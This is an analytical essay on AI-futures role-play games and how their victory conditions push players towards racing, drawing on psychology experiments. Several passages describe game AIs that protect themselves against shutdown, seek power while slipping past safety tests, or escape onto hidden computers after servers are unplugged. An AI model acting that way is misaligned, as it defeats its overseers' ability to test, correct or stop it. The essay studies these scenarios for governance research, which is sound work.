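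Gruetzemacher and colleagues say in a footnote that the game is implicitly, not explicitly, zero-sum. They don't elaborate, and strictly speaking it isn't zero-sum, since everyone can lose together and several teams can build safe AI. The race for power is much closer to zero-sum, because only one team can be three points ahead in cyber power. Players who see four teams and a heading about winning may also assume that only one team can win. The same slides include an instruction to act as one's character might, but no guidance for players whose character would be content with second place.

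The American government team has an extra aim that is not in the victory conditions, which is to stay in office. Every two turns, or four years of game time, a dice roll decides a presidential election, and the facilitator considers factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. A player who wants to stay in office therefore has to care about jobs even when they add nothing to hard power. The Chinese government team faces no equivalent vote.

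### Safety rolls and secret defections

Teams can research safety technologies in the technology tree, and a dice roll then usually decides whether the deployment turns out to be safe. The player slides don't list the odds for this roll, and facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged the safety of an advanced system. Two teams that took the same precautions in different sessions could therefore have faced different risks.

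In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offers the team that is about to deploy a chance to delay because of safety concerns. This makes the decision easier to interpret, because a team that goes ahead has usually considered waiting and decided against it. But the offer means less in the last of a game's four to six rounds, because a team that delays then gives up its chance to win by building AI.

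Facilitators can also run a defection check after the teams sign a treaty on AI, secretly asking each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties put more effort into verification when they negotiated the treaty, so a team that insists on inspections gets some protection.

The check makes the game more realistic in one respect, since a real government can always privately reconsider a treaty it has signed. But it may also create some of the cheating it is meant to detect, because a facilitator asks players who had taken the treaty for granted whether they would like to break it, perhaps with one turn left and a rival close to victory. Games that use the check could therefore have different rates of betrayal from games that don't, even if their players were equally trustworthy.

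### Why the designers added winners

CSER explains the victory conditions together with several other changes, including online play, concerns and a simpler technology system. The main aims were to keep the exercise focused on its objectives and to make it easier to evaluate. The team evaluates it with surveys before and after play, observation and facilitators' assessments. CSER doesn't claim that victory conditions make players behave more like real leaders.

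Avin and colleagues had found that free-form games went in so many directions that it was difficult to identify patterns. Common rules address this by making sessions easier to compare, but they also make it harder to use the game as evidence about racing. If every session offers the same victory, a pattern that appears in every session may result from that victory condition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024 under core rules that didn't change significantly, so those games can't show what the same people would have done without a way to win.

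In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this a significant change and leave the games that used it out of their analysis. They don't report a change to the victory conditions.

Free-form play also continued. CSER lists five versions of Intelligence Rising for different audiences: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, a free-form role-play for large groups, and another for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Statements about how people behave in Intelligence Rising are hard to interpret without knowing which version they played, because a minister in a free-form session and a student in the online version may have had quite different instructions about what to achieve.

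### Values drawn by dice in the AI 2027 exercise

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, each player's goals come from their character. Adler describes about a dozen people pursuing those goals and drawing on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security. Adler doesn't mention points or a winner. The Montréal organisers' instruction to act realistically is slightly stricter.

In Intelligence Rising, a company gets closer to AGI by assigning talent to it. In Adler's session, AI became more capable each round at the speed forecast in the published scenario AI 2027, including at training more powerful successors. A player who runs a lab in such a session can feel rushed even without a victory condition. Rapid progress there is poor evidence that the players wanted to go fast, because the designers had set most of the pace.

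Adler also writes that the players' choices would "hopefully lead the simulation to a peaceful ending", and that they could learn something if it ended otherwise. Players who share that hope may treat any other ending as a collective loss, even though it isn't a formal loss condition. Someone who plays the president to find out how humanity can survive is likely to be more cautious than someone who plays to beat China.

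The most distinctive goal belongs to the AI. The organisers set its values with a dice roll at the start because they think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. If the brief always made the AI hostile, every session would be about treachery, and experienced players would expect it. Letting the AI's player choose its values would make a lot depend on who volunteered. A roll avoids both problems, but somebody still has to decide how likely each set of values should be. The endings will be very different if the AI has good values in five sessions out of six rather than one out of six.

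Adler's character, the AI, could be as helpful as it liked until its survival conflicted with what was right for humanity. The other players could therefore change what the AI had reason to do. If the president threatened to shut it down, the two aims would conflict and, under its brief, the AI would have to protect itself, but the conflict might never arise if nobody threatened it.

The timing of the roll also affects players' incentives. In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll normally happens when a team deploys its system, so players have a reason to do safety research beforehand. After an opening roll like the one in Adler's session, the AI already has its values, and the humans' most urgent job is to find out what they are. Adler also points out that he isn't a superintelligence, and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. A person playing the AI may therefore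 pursue the goal they drew quite faithfully and still be much less dangerous than the character they represent.

### RAND's exercises with a single team

RAND, an American research organisation, removes almost all rivalry between players from its exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the players sit on the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Together, the players diagnose a crisis, discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend what the president should do.

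At the start of the scenario, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through digital systems around the world. The exercise takes two hours, and the report describes no winner or score.

Players represent the interests and responsibilities of their posts, but they don't have to stick to them or imitate any real official. A treasury secretary and a defence secretary can still disagree because they worry about different things, but neither gains when the other fails. Two of the four groups also included current or former senior officials in roles they knew from experience, so those players had less need to guess what someone in that role would want.

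Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which questions officials would ask in such a crisis, and which capabilities and plans they would wish they had. Scoring players could make this harder to learn. If the organisers gave points for a quick decision, a player who lacked some information might not say so, even though the organisers would want to know.

The format is less useful for studying races. Every player works for the United States, and China appears only in the scenario, where it can't respond to what the players recommend. The second turn also follows a script, so it would open with rogue AI agents even if the group had decided to mobilise against China in the first. Players might favour haste because they identify with one country, and no opposing player would make them face the consequences. The exercise can therefore reveal national rivalry in officials' advice, but it can't show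 whether two governments that react to each other would end up racing.

RAND's center for the geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these exercises for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*. That is several times the 43 games in the Intelligence Rising analysis, so an official who has taken part in an AI game may well never have played one with a winner.

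### Secret goals and an optional winner

*AGI development role-playing game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simplified game based on a session of Intelligence Rising. Its 8 to 20 players form groups that represent the American and Chinese governments, Tencent, Alphabet and the AI alignment community, which works to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One to three organisers give each group its own goals, resources and weaknesses. These should resemble real life, and each group keeps its own hidden from the others.

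The game lasts five rounds of three years each. At the end, the organisers may declare one or more winners, based on which groups achieved their starting goals. This is an absolute score, and how competitive the game is depends on the goals the organisers write, so it can vary between sessions that use the same one-page rules. For example, if the American government wants low unemployment and Tencent wants to expand in Southeast Asia, both can win, but the American and Chinese governments can't both win if America wants to stay ahead of China in every field of AI and China wants to catch up.

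Weaknesses are a useful addition to goals because they let organisers include constraints that a goal alone would miss. For example, a president who wants to nationalise an AI company could have a hostile Congress as a weakness. Without that weakness, the player might act more freely than a real president could.

Secrecy makes the players' behaviour harder to interpret. When Alphabet refuses to share its research, the Chinese team can't tell whether Alphabet has a goal that requires secrecy or is just being cautious, so it may assume the worst and speed up. Real governments also struggle to judge each other's intentions, but they have usually had decades to observe their rivals, while these players have had perhaps half an hour.

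The published rules contain no collective loss condition. An organiser can narrate a catastrophe, and most groups would then presumably fail to achieve their goals, though that depends on the goals. The prospect of a winner can affect play only if the organisers mention it beforehand.

### Contrary Sim's overlapping goals

Contrary Sim, the game that Contrary Research built for a retreat, is the most competitive of these games on paper. Each of its five teams has a written win condition made up of several aims:

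- The United States has to keep its lead in AI, keep the country stable and prevent anyone else, including American labs, from gaining unchecked power.
- China has to close the gap in computing power, achieve strategic autonomy and avoid being shut out by American export controls.
- OpenBrain, the leading lab, has to stay at the frontier, ship products, avoid nationalisation and not build anything it can't control.
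- A rival lab that focuses on safety has to prove that safe AI can succeed commercially without going bankrupt, shape regulation in its favour and warn the world in time if alignment fails.
- A coalition of the European Union, Britain and other allies has to stop any single actor from dominating, establish enforceable global rules and stay economically relevant.

Several of these aims require another player to do worse. China can close the gap by building more data centres or by sabotaging American ones, and its win condition doesn't favour either method. Only the two labs' conditions directly mention losing control of AI or alignment failure. A Chinese team that ignores warnings about a misaligned system is following its brief, whereas in Intelligence Rising it would risk a defeat that the rules spell out for everyone.

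Every team also has four private measures, each scored from 0 to 100, which the AI game master updates after every round. The highest composite score wins, which amounts to a leaderboard that players see at the end, although the rules also tell players that the teams are pursuing different things and that "there's no single leaderboard".

This means a team can lose by cooperating. Suppose OpenBrain has a composite score of 62 and the other lab has 60. If they share their safety research, OpenBrain gains three points and the other lab gains six. Both are better off by their own measures, but OpenBrain now loses 65 to 66. It couldn't calculate this during play, because each team sees only its own scores. Hiding the scores should also prevent some desperate gambles, since the team in last place doesn't know it is last.

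Each team also has a secret personal objective, which the organisers reveal at the end. The rules describe it as separate from the scores and add that "both matter", but don't explain how to weigh them. A team could meet its written win condition, achieve its secret objective and still lose on points. Players have very little time to think about this. Each round has a 30-second briefing, then two minutes each for open discussion, private talks and submitting actions, so all six rounds add up to about 39 minutes of timed play. Most people will probably fall back on whichever goal is easiest to remember, which is likely the score because it moves up or down after each round.

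The team with the highest composite score wins even if the game ends in catastrophe, which is one of the possible outcomes in 2028. The AI game master might lower everyone's scores in a disaster, but that would change the ranking only if it lowered some more than others. The instructions also invite teams to "betray publicly stated positions" in their private talks, so a team's betrayal is weak evidence about whether real AI companies would keep their promises.

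### Motives in No Man's Land

Lux Capital gives the players of *No Man's Land* biographies with conflicting motives. The eight characters are five chief executives of AI companies, a congressional liaison, a budget director and a defence official. The head of DarkLark is passionate about the National Security Agency's mission and good at selling to the government, but AI is expensive to develop and the money is in the private sector. The head of EagerSource began advocating open-source software after federal prosecutors charged them for reporting a flaw in a bank's website. The budget director is loyal to the president's pledge to replace federal workers with AI, while the congressional liaison wants to restore Congress's power.

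Several of these people compete for reasons unrelated to being first to a powerful AI. The head of BoldPrecision, for example, dislikes being shown up by ambitious teenagers, which is a petty but believable motive. If the victory condition were reaching AGI, a player who acted on that motive would be playing badly.

Under the heading "Scenario Goals", the public description also lists trade-offs that the designers want players to think about, such as safety against capability and commercial competition against cooperation. These are teaching goals, and a player can't win by achieving them. The description doesn't mention a winner or a score, but Lux Capital says the game has a venture capital economy, so money may serve as an unofficial score.

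### The goals side by side

Of these games, only Contrary Sim ranks every team by a points total, and only the online version of Intelligence Rising has an explicit rule under which everyone loses.

| Game | Who wins | What is scored or judged | Can everyone lose? | When the game ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, early free-form versions | Nobody | Players judge how well their role met its goals | No formal rule | Usually after four to eight turns, often when transformative AI appears |
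| Intelligence Rising, online version | A team with a lasting 3-point lead in one power, or with safe transformative AI | Hard, soft and cyber power, budget, and the safety of any transformative AI | Yes, if stability reaches 0 or transformative AI is unsafe | After four to six rounds, or earlier if a team gains a decisive advantage |
| AI 2027 exercise, in Adler's account | No winner described | No score described; players pursue their characters' goals | No formal rule described, though the story can end badly | No fixed ending described |
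| RAND's Robot Insurgency | No winner described | No score described; notetakers record issues, capabilities and plans | No formal rule described | After two turns, in about two hours |
| *AGI development role-playing game* | Optionally, any group that achieved its goals | Each group's secret goals | No formal rule | After five rounds |
| Contrary Sim | The team with the highest composite score | Four private measures, with a separate secret objective | No formal rule | After six rounds |
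| *No Man's Land*, public description | No winner described | No score described | No formal rule described | No fixed ending described |

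## What facilitators and players report from the games

The longest record of play under one of these rulebooks covers the online version of Intelligence Rising, which has two ways to win and two ways for everyone to lose. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most groups had 8 to 12 players, though sessions at conferences had as many as 60.

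Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their findings from the three facilitators' recollections. After each game, the facilitator could fill in a form that asked them to describe the main events and rank eleven themes, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for talent. The facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, later gave each of them the forms from their own games. Each separately wrote down which storylines, strategies and behaviours had recurred, and Saeri then led a session in which they grouped their answers. The findings are therefore three people's impressions, mostly reported with words like "often" instead of counts.

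### Racing, late safety work and attacks on the leader

Several of the patterns bear directly on players' incentives. For each of them, some rule of the game could be part of the cause.

| What the facilitators saw | How often | A rule that may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies race each other | Almost always, when all research is public | Safe transformative AI wins the game |
| The runner-up's side attacks the leader | In quite a few games | Second place earns nothing |
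| Several teams build transformative AI on the final turn | Often | More than one team can win this way |
| Someone breaks an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly | Usually, in the few games that had one | The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply |
| A team delays deployment over imminent safety concerns | Never | The choice comes near the end of the game |

In the race between companies, teams poach each other's researchers and put talent into projects that will bring in more talent. Companies that want transformative AI spend most of their research effort on developing it. They either ignore safety until the end or try to persuade governments to pay for it. When transformative AI is close, they hurriedly research the missing safety technologies and urge everyone else to help. Yet they spend much of the game telling both governments how important AI safety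 is, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call hypocritical.

Leaving safety research to others may also be a sensible way to play. A company that does the research early falls behind, while everyone benefits from a safer world, so each company would prefer that another do the work. Real companies have that incentive too. The game adds a prize for finishing and a deadline, and the facilitators' reports don't separate their effects.

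The facilitators attribute the attacks on leaders to "bad losers", which fits a trailing player who has nothing left to lose. But they also say that without a treaty protecting other countries' independence, a government may see a rival's transformative AI as a threat to its own existence. In some games, the other side started a war even though the leader had done excellent safety work, because it feared living permanently under the leader's values.

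A treaty guaranteeing the loser's independence could help distinguish between these two explanations. It should make players less likely to attack if they fear domination, but not if they attack because second place scores nothing, since the loser still loses. The facilitators came to think that such treaties are often necessary for the best outcomes, which suggests that at least some players cared about more than winning. However, groups that negotiate one are probably more cooperative to begin with.

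Some patterns come partly from the facilitator. Several teams often finish together because a research breakthrough has become public, and sometimes the facilitator introduces it as an independent discovery. Every team with enough talent can then try to deploy. If three do, and each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 51%. A facilitator who announces a discovery to keep the game moving may therefore make a bad ending much more likely.

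A collective loss condition may also be too weak to restrain players, because each can see global stability falling and still leave it to others to restore it. In the facilitators' example, stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, close to the 0 at which everyone loses, mainly because of unaddressed harms from AI products and hostile acts between the United States and China.

Players also respond to smaller rewards. The American team was preoccupied with elections much of the time, and sometimes used its actions only to improve its chances of re-election. Players organised their policies around staying in office even though it did not count towards victory.

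### A treaty undone by the three-point rule

In one early online session, a victory condition changed the course of the game. Gruetzemacher ran the session, which may well be one of the 43, for five players. Two played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. He and three of the players wrote accounts of it afterwards.

China began with 5 points of cyber power and the United States with 4. China's player had planned to concentrate on AI, but switched to secret cyber operations in the first round, partly because a lasting three-point lead wins the game. Meanwhile, the American team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most research on AI capabilities and focus on safety. All four teams eventually joined the agreement.

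Then China came close to winning on cyber power. The American team told Alphabet that it would ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, which the agreement prohibited. Alphabet went further and openly started work on AGI. Its player reasoned that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research, so if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be Alphabet. This reasoning is close to the "saviour premium" in Tan's model.

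China responded by attacking Alphabet's headquarters and servers, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. China's coalition still gained a decisive advantage in cyber power.

One of the American players later regretted not realising sooner that another team winning was better than everyone losing. During the game, the player had partly seen that someone who cares enough about the world's survival should hardly mind who wins, but acting on that thought seemed wrong in what was meant to be a fun, competitive game. In the Armstrong model's terms, the player's own enmity was low, but they played as though it were high because they thought that was how the game was meant to be played. They also said that nothing in the rules had rewarded their early efforts to cooperate, and asked for a version that everyone could win together.

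This is about the closest the reports come to a clear case of artificial racing. A real American government might also break a treaty if China were about to dominate cyberspace, but it would have no reason to think a three-point lead would settle everything within one turn.

The players' personalities and experience mattered too. The person who played China had asked for that role. This player expected the others to be kind people who wanted a happy ending, and enjoyed the chance to outmanoeuvre them. Having played before also helped them act decisively from the first turn. An observer who knew only the moves could easily have taken them as evidence about the Chinese government.

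### The offer to wait

In the 43-game study, no team chose to delay deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators almost always offered the choice. Many of the players knew about AI risk before they arrived and had spent the afternoon talking about safety in character.

The number of games makes this hard to attribute to luck. If facilitators made the offer in 40 games and the games were independent, a true delay rate above about 7% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no delays. Poor memory is also less of a concern here than for findings reported with words like "often", because a team that stopped at the last moment would have been memorable.

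The finding is much harder to interpret as evidence of people's willingness to wait, because a team that waits on the last turn gives up the win. Other teams are often about to deploy too, so waiting removes only one of several dangers. And after three or four hours of build-up, players presumably want to see the dice roll.

The session with the broken treaty hints at how players behave without a rival. The China player had been the most ruthless all afternoon, but after defeating everyone else, they decided to spend years checking their safety procedures before fully deploying their AI services. If this game was among the 43, either the facilitators did not count this wait as a delay over imminent concerns, or their phrase "no team" is slightly too strong.

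Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that players sometimes paused AI development earlier, before reaching AGI or its equivalent. These games frequently ended better because players had time to verify that their systems were safe. The pauses often prevented catastrophes, although the facilitators think they were "perhaps less realistic". They don't say how many games had a pause. If most pauses involved agreements, there can't have been very many, since only a few games had an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly.

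An early pause sets a team back less, because the game goes on and the team can still win. Rivals have time to respond with restraint, and verification has time to work. These advantages are gone once transformative AI is within reach. Last-minute negotiations usually failed to produce terms that satisfied both governments, and when players did reach a hasty agreement, someone often broke it before the game ended.

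The refusal to wait is good evidence that people who reach the last turn of this game go ahead, but weaker evidence that people who take AI risk seriously can't stop. The facilitators don't compare teams that had one turn left with teams that had three, which would help to show how much of the refusal comes from the turn limit. They also don't show that the early pauses caused the better endings. A group that agrees to pause may also share its safety research and avoid wars, and any of these could have led to the better ending. The facilitators also saw players take strong action on safety early in a game and then lose interest in later turns.

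### Racing before there was a winner

Victory conditions were not the only reason for the race, because players also raced before the designers introduced them. In those earlier games, described by Avin and colleagues, players pursued their role's goals and judged their own performance in the debrief. In almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced technologies with all the resources they could spare, even when the value of the next advance was unclear and earlier ones had already proved risky or destabilising.

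That is fairly strong evidence that the victory conditions aren't solely to blame, but it comes from only a few games. The pattern appeared in the more structured version, which has a technology tree and limited AI talent, and the designers were still changing its rules.

At least three features of that version could have encouraged players to keep going:

- The technology tree showed players a row of more advanced technologies that they could unlock. A person looking at a half-explored tree tends to want to explore the rest of it, whether or not it is in their character's interest.
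- Each organisation had talent to assign every turn, and the rules offered only research or product development as uses for it. A company that wanted to stop had no equally obvious thing to do with its researchers.
- The games covered several years of unusually fast progress in one afternoon. Players had little time to learn what an advance had done to the world before they had to decide on the next one.

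Avin and colleagues noticed that as the number of available projects grew, some players felt overwhelmed and chose at random, took the first project that seemed good enough, or aimed for a distant technology. The designers attributed this partly to the game's mechanics but thought that real decision-makers might have the same problem, in which case some of what looks like ambition is a response to having too many options.

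The early players may also have judged their characters correctly. Alphabet's chief executive probably would keep funding AI research after a few bad surprises. The early games can't separate this explanation from the effects of the technology tree.

The comparison is also limited because the 2020 pattern concerns research, whereas the finding about delays concerns deployment. Avin and colleagues don't report how often a team in the early games had a dangerous system ready and decided to wait. Victory conditions could have had little effect on how fast players advanced through the technology tree but a large effect on what they did with the most advanced systems.

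Cooperation seems to have been more likely in the early version, judging by the designers' account. They found that players often needed agreements on AI safety for everyone to achieve a good outcome, and that a common threat could lead players to forgive earlier spying and sabotage. Agreements came more easily if they began early or if the players were inclined to be helpful. Each player in that version judged their own success, so all of them could achieve a good outcome. In the later version, a team that met neither victory condition did not win, even if the world was doing well.

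### When humanity wins or loses

People who have played the AI Futures Project's exercise and similar games also talk about winning, but they usually mean that humanity survived or kept control.

Thomas Kwa took part in two versions of the exercise. In the first, the American leadership was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players would expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

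Kwa attributes the difference mainly to bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, it could otherwise keep racing and probably win, so China is glad to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes one, it has nothing to offer an American government that is ahead and doesn't care about the risk. China couldn't persuade partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. It also had little time, since the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence.

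It is plausible that giving one powerful player a different goal can end the race, while giving the same goal to a weaker player achieves little, but two games are weak evidence for this. The organisers changed the government's priorities and its competence together, so either could have mattered more. In the second game, the AI's player also drew the AI's goals from a range of possibilities, and the resulting AI sought power within some ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrantly bad actions that this AI wouldn't take. A luckier draw might have given the humans a better ending without any change in China's position.

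Another person involved in the second game thought China had been too timid, and wanted to try again to see whether it could "pull off a win" by seeking a deal sooner. Replaying a game is a useful way to look for strategies, but it also means that experienced players may treat the game as a puzzle with a solution. Real governments can't do that because they get only one attempt.

In other games, players showed the restraint that was missing at the end of Intelligence Rising and still lost. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a first-hand account of a session with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI went rogue, and the players shut it down internationally by unplugging all the servers. This took a few months, by which time a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The group largely agreed that this AI would outmanoeuvre everyone.

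The players decided from the final position that they had lost, without a scoring rule, so the result depended on what they already believed about superintelligence. A group that expected an escaped AI to struggle without its data centres could have played the same game and called it a victory. The account does show that people can agree to a drastic shutdown in a game when the warning is clear enough.

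*AI 92 Behind the Curve* includes similar lessons from a tabletop game. Players are strongly drawn towards trusting the AIs at some point and accepting that everyone is doomed if the AIs turn out to be misaligned. Another lesson was that players should halt the game if they realise they can't win. In a contest with one winner, a trailing player is usually advised to take a bigger risk instead. That advice doesn't fit a game where winning means that humanity survives, because a player who has fallen behind can still lose everything.

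A shared idea of winning doesn't reliably prevent a race, though. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the AI 2027 exercise about the future of farming. They took the roles of governments, AI labs, meat companies, funders and campaigners over four rounds in three hours, and the organisers mention no winner in their account. The United States and China agreed to a pause, but the agreement soon collapsed. By the last round, China was stockpiling food and a world war seemed close. The organisers had run two earlier sessions, one with the original scenario and one with an animal welfare scenario, and say every run ended with the two countries escalating.

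These players had spent their careers on animal welfare, so it is harder to argue that they raced because they came to a game about racing. But all three sessions used much the same template, with rapid AI progress and great-power rivalry, and the Warsaw scenario also gave American labs AGI after the second round. The organisers said that in future they would focus more of the players' actions on animals, because the AI race had taken up so much of the game.

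Goals may influence players less in larger games, because nobody can follow everything that happens. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences interviewed players of Age of Intelligence, a megagame (a role-play in which many teams play at once). Players used the word "chaos" in the interviews, though not always as a complaint. With so many teams and opposing goals, a player might race because of a rumour from the next table and never work out whether racing improves their score.

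### Who plays and who watches

None of these reports has a comparison group. The 43 games all used essentially the same rules, and the earlier games differed from them in much more than the victory conditions. Runners-up attacked in quite a few games, but nobody knows how many would have attacked if second place had been worth something.

The people who watched the games had also designed them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this steers the stories, both explicitly and implicitly. Most decisions in the game are free-form actions that the facilitator judges on the spot. The three facilitators regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions aren't independent. Over the years, they became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. A facilitator who has seen several runners-up attack may start to describe the leader's progress in more threatening terms, which would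 make the next attack more likely.

The players were unusual too. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of them already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and concern about AI risk is common in that community. This could have affected the results in either direction. People who fear AI are probably more careful than most executives, which would make their refusal to delay even more worrying. But they may also expect a race to end badly and play accordingly. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* tells players that the game will help them "pre-empt problems that may arise", so they begin fairly sure that something will go wrong.

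In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suggest that this could reflect the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. One of the American players in the session with the broken treaty reported repeatedly switching between acting as a real administration would and acting as an altruist in the White House would.

The facilitators found that players representing China tended to take AI safety at least as seriously as those representing the American government, and that the companies were usually the least responsible. The portrayals of China need particular caution because most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Even those who seemed confident were not necessarily accurate. The finding may reflect how Western players imagine a disciplined Chinese government more than what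 Beijing would do.

More than half of the 43 games have no written form, so accounts of them rely on memory, which is also selective. The forms that exist asked about themes the designers had already chosen, most of them dramatic, such as military threats and espionage. A session in which a government quietly funded safety research for ten years would give facilitators little to record under those themes. Published accounts by players are probably even more selective. Adler called his *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, and players whose views stayed the same have less reason to write about the game. Gruetzemacher described the session with the broken treaty as the most interesting he had run since the game went online, so it is unlikely to be typical.

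Repeating a scenario can at least show how much a game depends on the group playing it. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times with different participants, and Smith and colleagues summarise six runs of another, Two Moonshots. But every group had the same job of advising the American president. To learn how a victory condition affects play, an organiser would have to give similar groups the same scenario and tell only some of them that there was a way to win.

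## Laboratory experiments on goals, prizes and racing

Psychologists began making comparisons of this kind in the 1950s. They used games, mostly the prisoner's dilemma, that were simple enough for them to change the players' goal and keep everything else the same.

### Telling players what to want

Deutsch (1958), in *Trust and suspicion*, gave three groups different instructions for the same dilemma. He told the cooperative group to treat the other player's welfare as equally important to their own, a second group to care only about themselves, and the competitive group to do as well as they could and also better than the other player. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa, in *Trust*, report that 89% of participants in the cooperative group trusted each other enough to cooperate, compared with 12.5% in the competitive group.

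The competitive instruction changes how players value the payoffs. In the usual version of the dilemma, two suspects get one year in prison each if both stay silent and six years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years. A suspect who only wants a shorter sentence than the other has no reason to prefer one year each to six years each, because both are ties. Staying silent can get that suspect an equal or longer sentence, but never a shorter one.

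Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa point out that Deutsch reported no check on whether participants had adopted the goal he gave them. Some may have just done what they thought he wanted. This would be a serious flaw in most experiments, but it matters less for AI futures games because a role brief works in much the same way. A player who races because the brief says "stay ahead of America" is also doing what the organiser seems to want.

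The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI futures games, though. Deutsch's participants had one instruction and two possible moves, while a player in these games reads a brief with several aims, then spends hours talking to people who want other things.

### The same dilemma under another name

Later experimenters kept the same instructions and changed only the name of the game. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". Among 48 participants, cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the community name, according to a review of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). Liberman and colleagues also asked other people to predict how the players would behave. The players' reputations did not predict who would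 cooperate, and the name affected cooperation far more than those people had expected.

The effect has shrunk in larger studies. In *Social framing effects* (2012), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues found it again with a stock market label, with a difference of 18.5 points among 448 participants. Columbus and colleagues found a difference of 10.7 points in 2020. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, who called their second version a banker's game, found 8.9 points in the opposite direction in 2015. Weighting these four results by number of participants gives an average of about 15.5 points. This average is crude but probably a better estimate than the famous 34.6.

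A game's name seems to matter less when there are more than two players, though repetition may bring the effect back. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports an experiment with 188 people at ETH Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each had 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. When people made a single decision, the name made no reliable difference to contributions. Over ten rounds, people contributed more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game, where contributions fell steeply. The ten-round result is more relevant to AI futures games, which have several players and several turns.

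Ellingsen and colleagues also found that the difference between names vanished when only one of the two players had a choice to make, and when the players moved one after the other. The word "community" therefore seems to change what people expect of each other, and many will cooperate if they think the other player will. If it made people kinder, it should have worked in those versions too. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, found a similar pattern when they described the same choice as giving or as taking. The wording affected behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but not when one person decided how to divide some money and had no other player's move to guess.

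A facilitator who introduces a game as being about "the AI race" may therefore cause some of the racing, even before anyone has read a brief. Each team expects the others to race and hurries so as not to be the only careful one. This effect should be strongest when all the teams submit secret actions at the same time, as in Contrary Sim, and weaker when one government can make the first move in public.

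The setting might also affect how players behave. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes an experiment by Eiser and Bhavnani (1974), in which people cooperated more when they thought a prisoner's dilemma represented international negotiations than when they thought it represented economic bargaining. Most AI futures games include both settings. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators found company players less responsible than government players, and part of that difference could come from what people associate with business.

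### Points, prizes and finishing ahead

People also bring their own goals to a game. In the 1960s, David Messick and Charles McClintock helped start research on how much weight people give to another person's result, and psychologists still sort players into types by this weight. The Zurich experimenters used a scale that runs from wanting to be further ahead of the other person, through plain self-interest, to wanting the best total for both, and then to altruism. In the Armstrong model's terms, these people start with different levels of enmity, regardless of the game's rules.

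In some of the earliest laboratory games, from around 1960, players wanted to be ahead so much that they often gave up points to make their opponent lose even more. They did this even in a game where cooperating earned them more whatever the other player did. Seeing both scores makes this easier, because players can see the gap they want to widen or close. A ranking can have a similar effect even without a prize. In experiments on giving, people gave less when the experimenters ranked them by earnings and more when they ranked them by generosity.

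A different comparison might lead competitive players to cooperate. *Cooperation and Competitive Goals* describes an experiment in which players who liked to be ahead saw their own score, the other player's and, in some cases, an invented average. The researchers set that average so that two players who competed would both compare poorly with it, while two who cooperated would both compare well. They predicted that competitive players would then learn to cooperate. An AI futures game could similarly show each team how the same role had fared in earlier sessions.

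What the points are worth also matters. *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy* cites an experiment by Gallo (1966) in which pairs who played for money cooperated more than pairs who played for imaginary points. A player who gives up imaginary points to beat a stranger loses nothing outside the game, whereas one who gives up real money does. AI futures games use imaginary points, if they use any, so their players lose less by indulging a wish to win than most people in laboratories do.

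Experiments on contests bear more directly on victory conditions. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise them as showing that people often take greater risks when doing so could improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win, and when more of the prize goes to the winner. They add that the effect depends on the contest's rules, gender and whether a person has won or lost before. The general pattern fits the trailing player who attacks the leader in Intelligence Rising.

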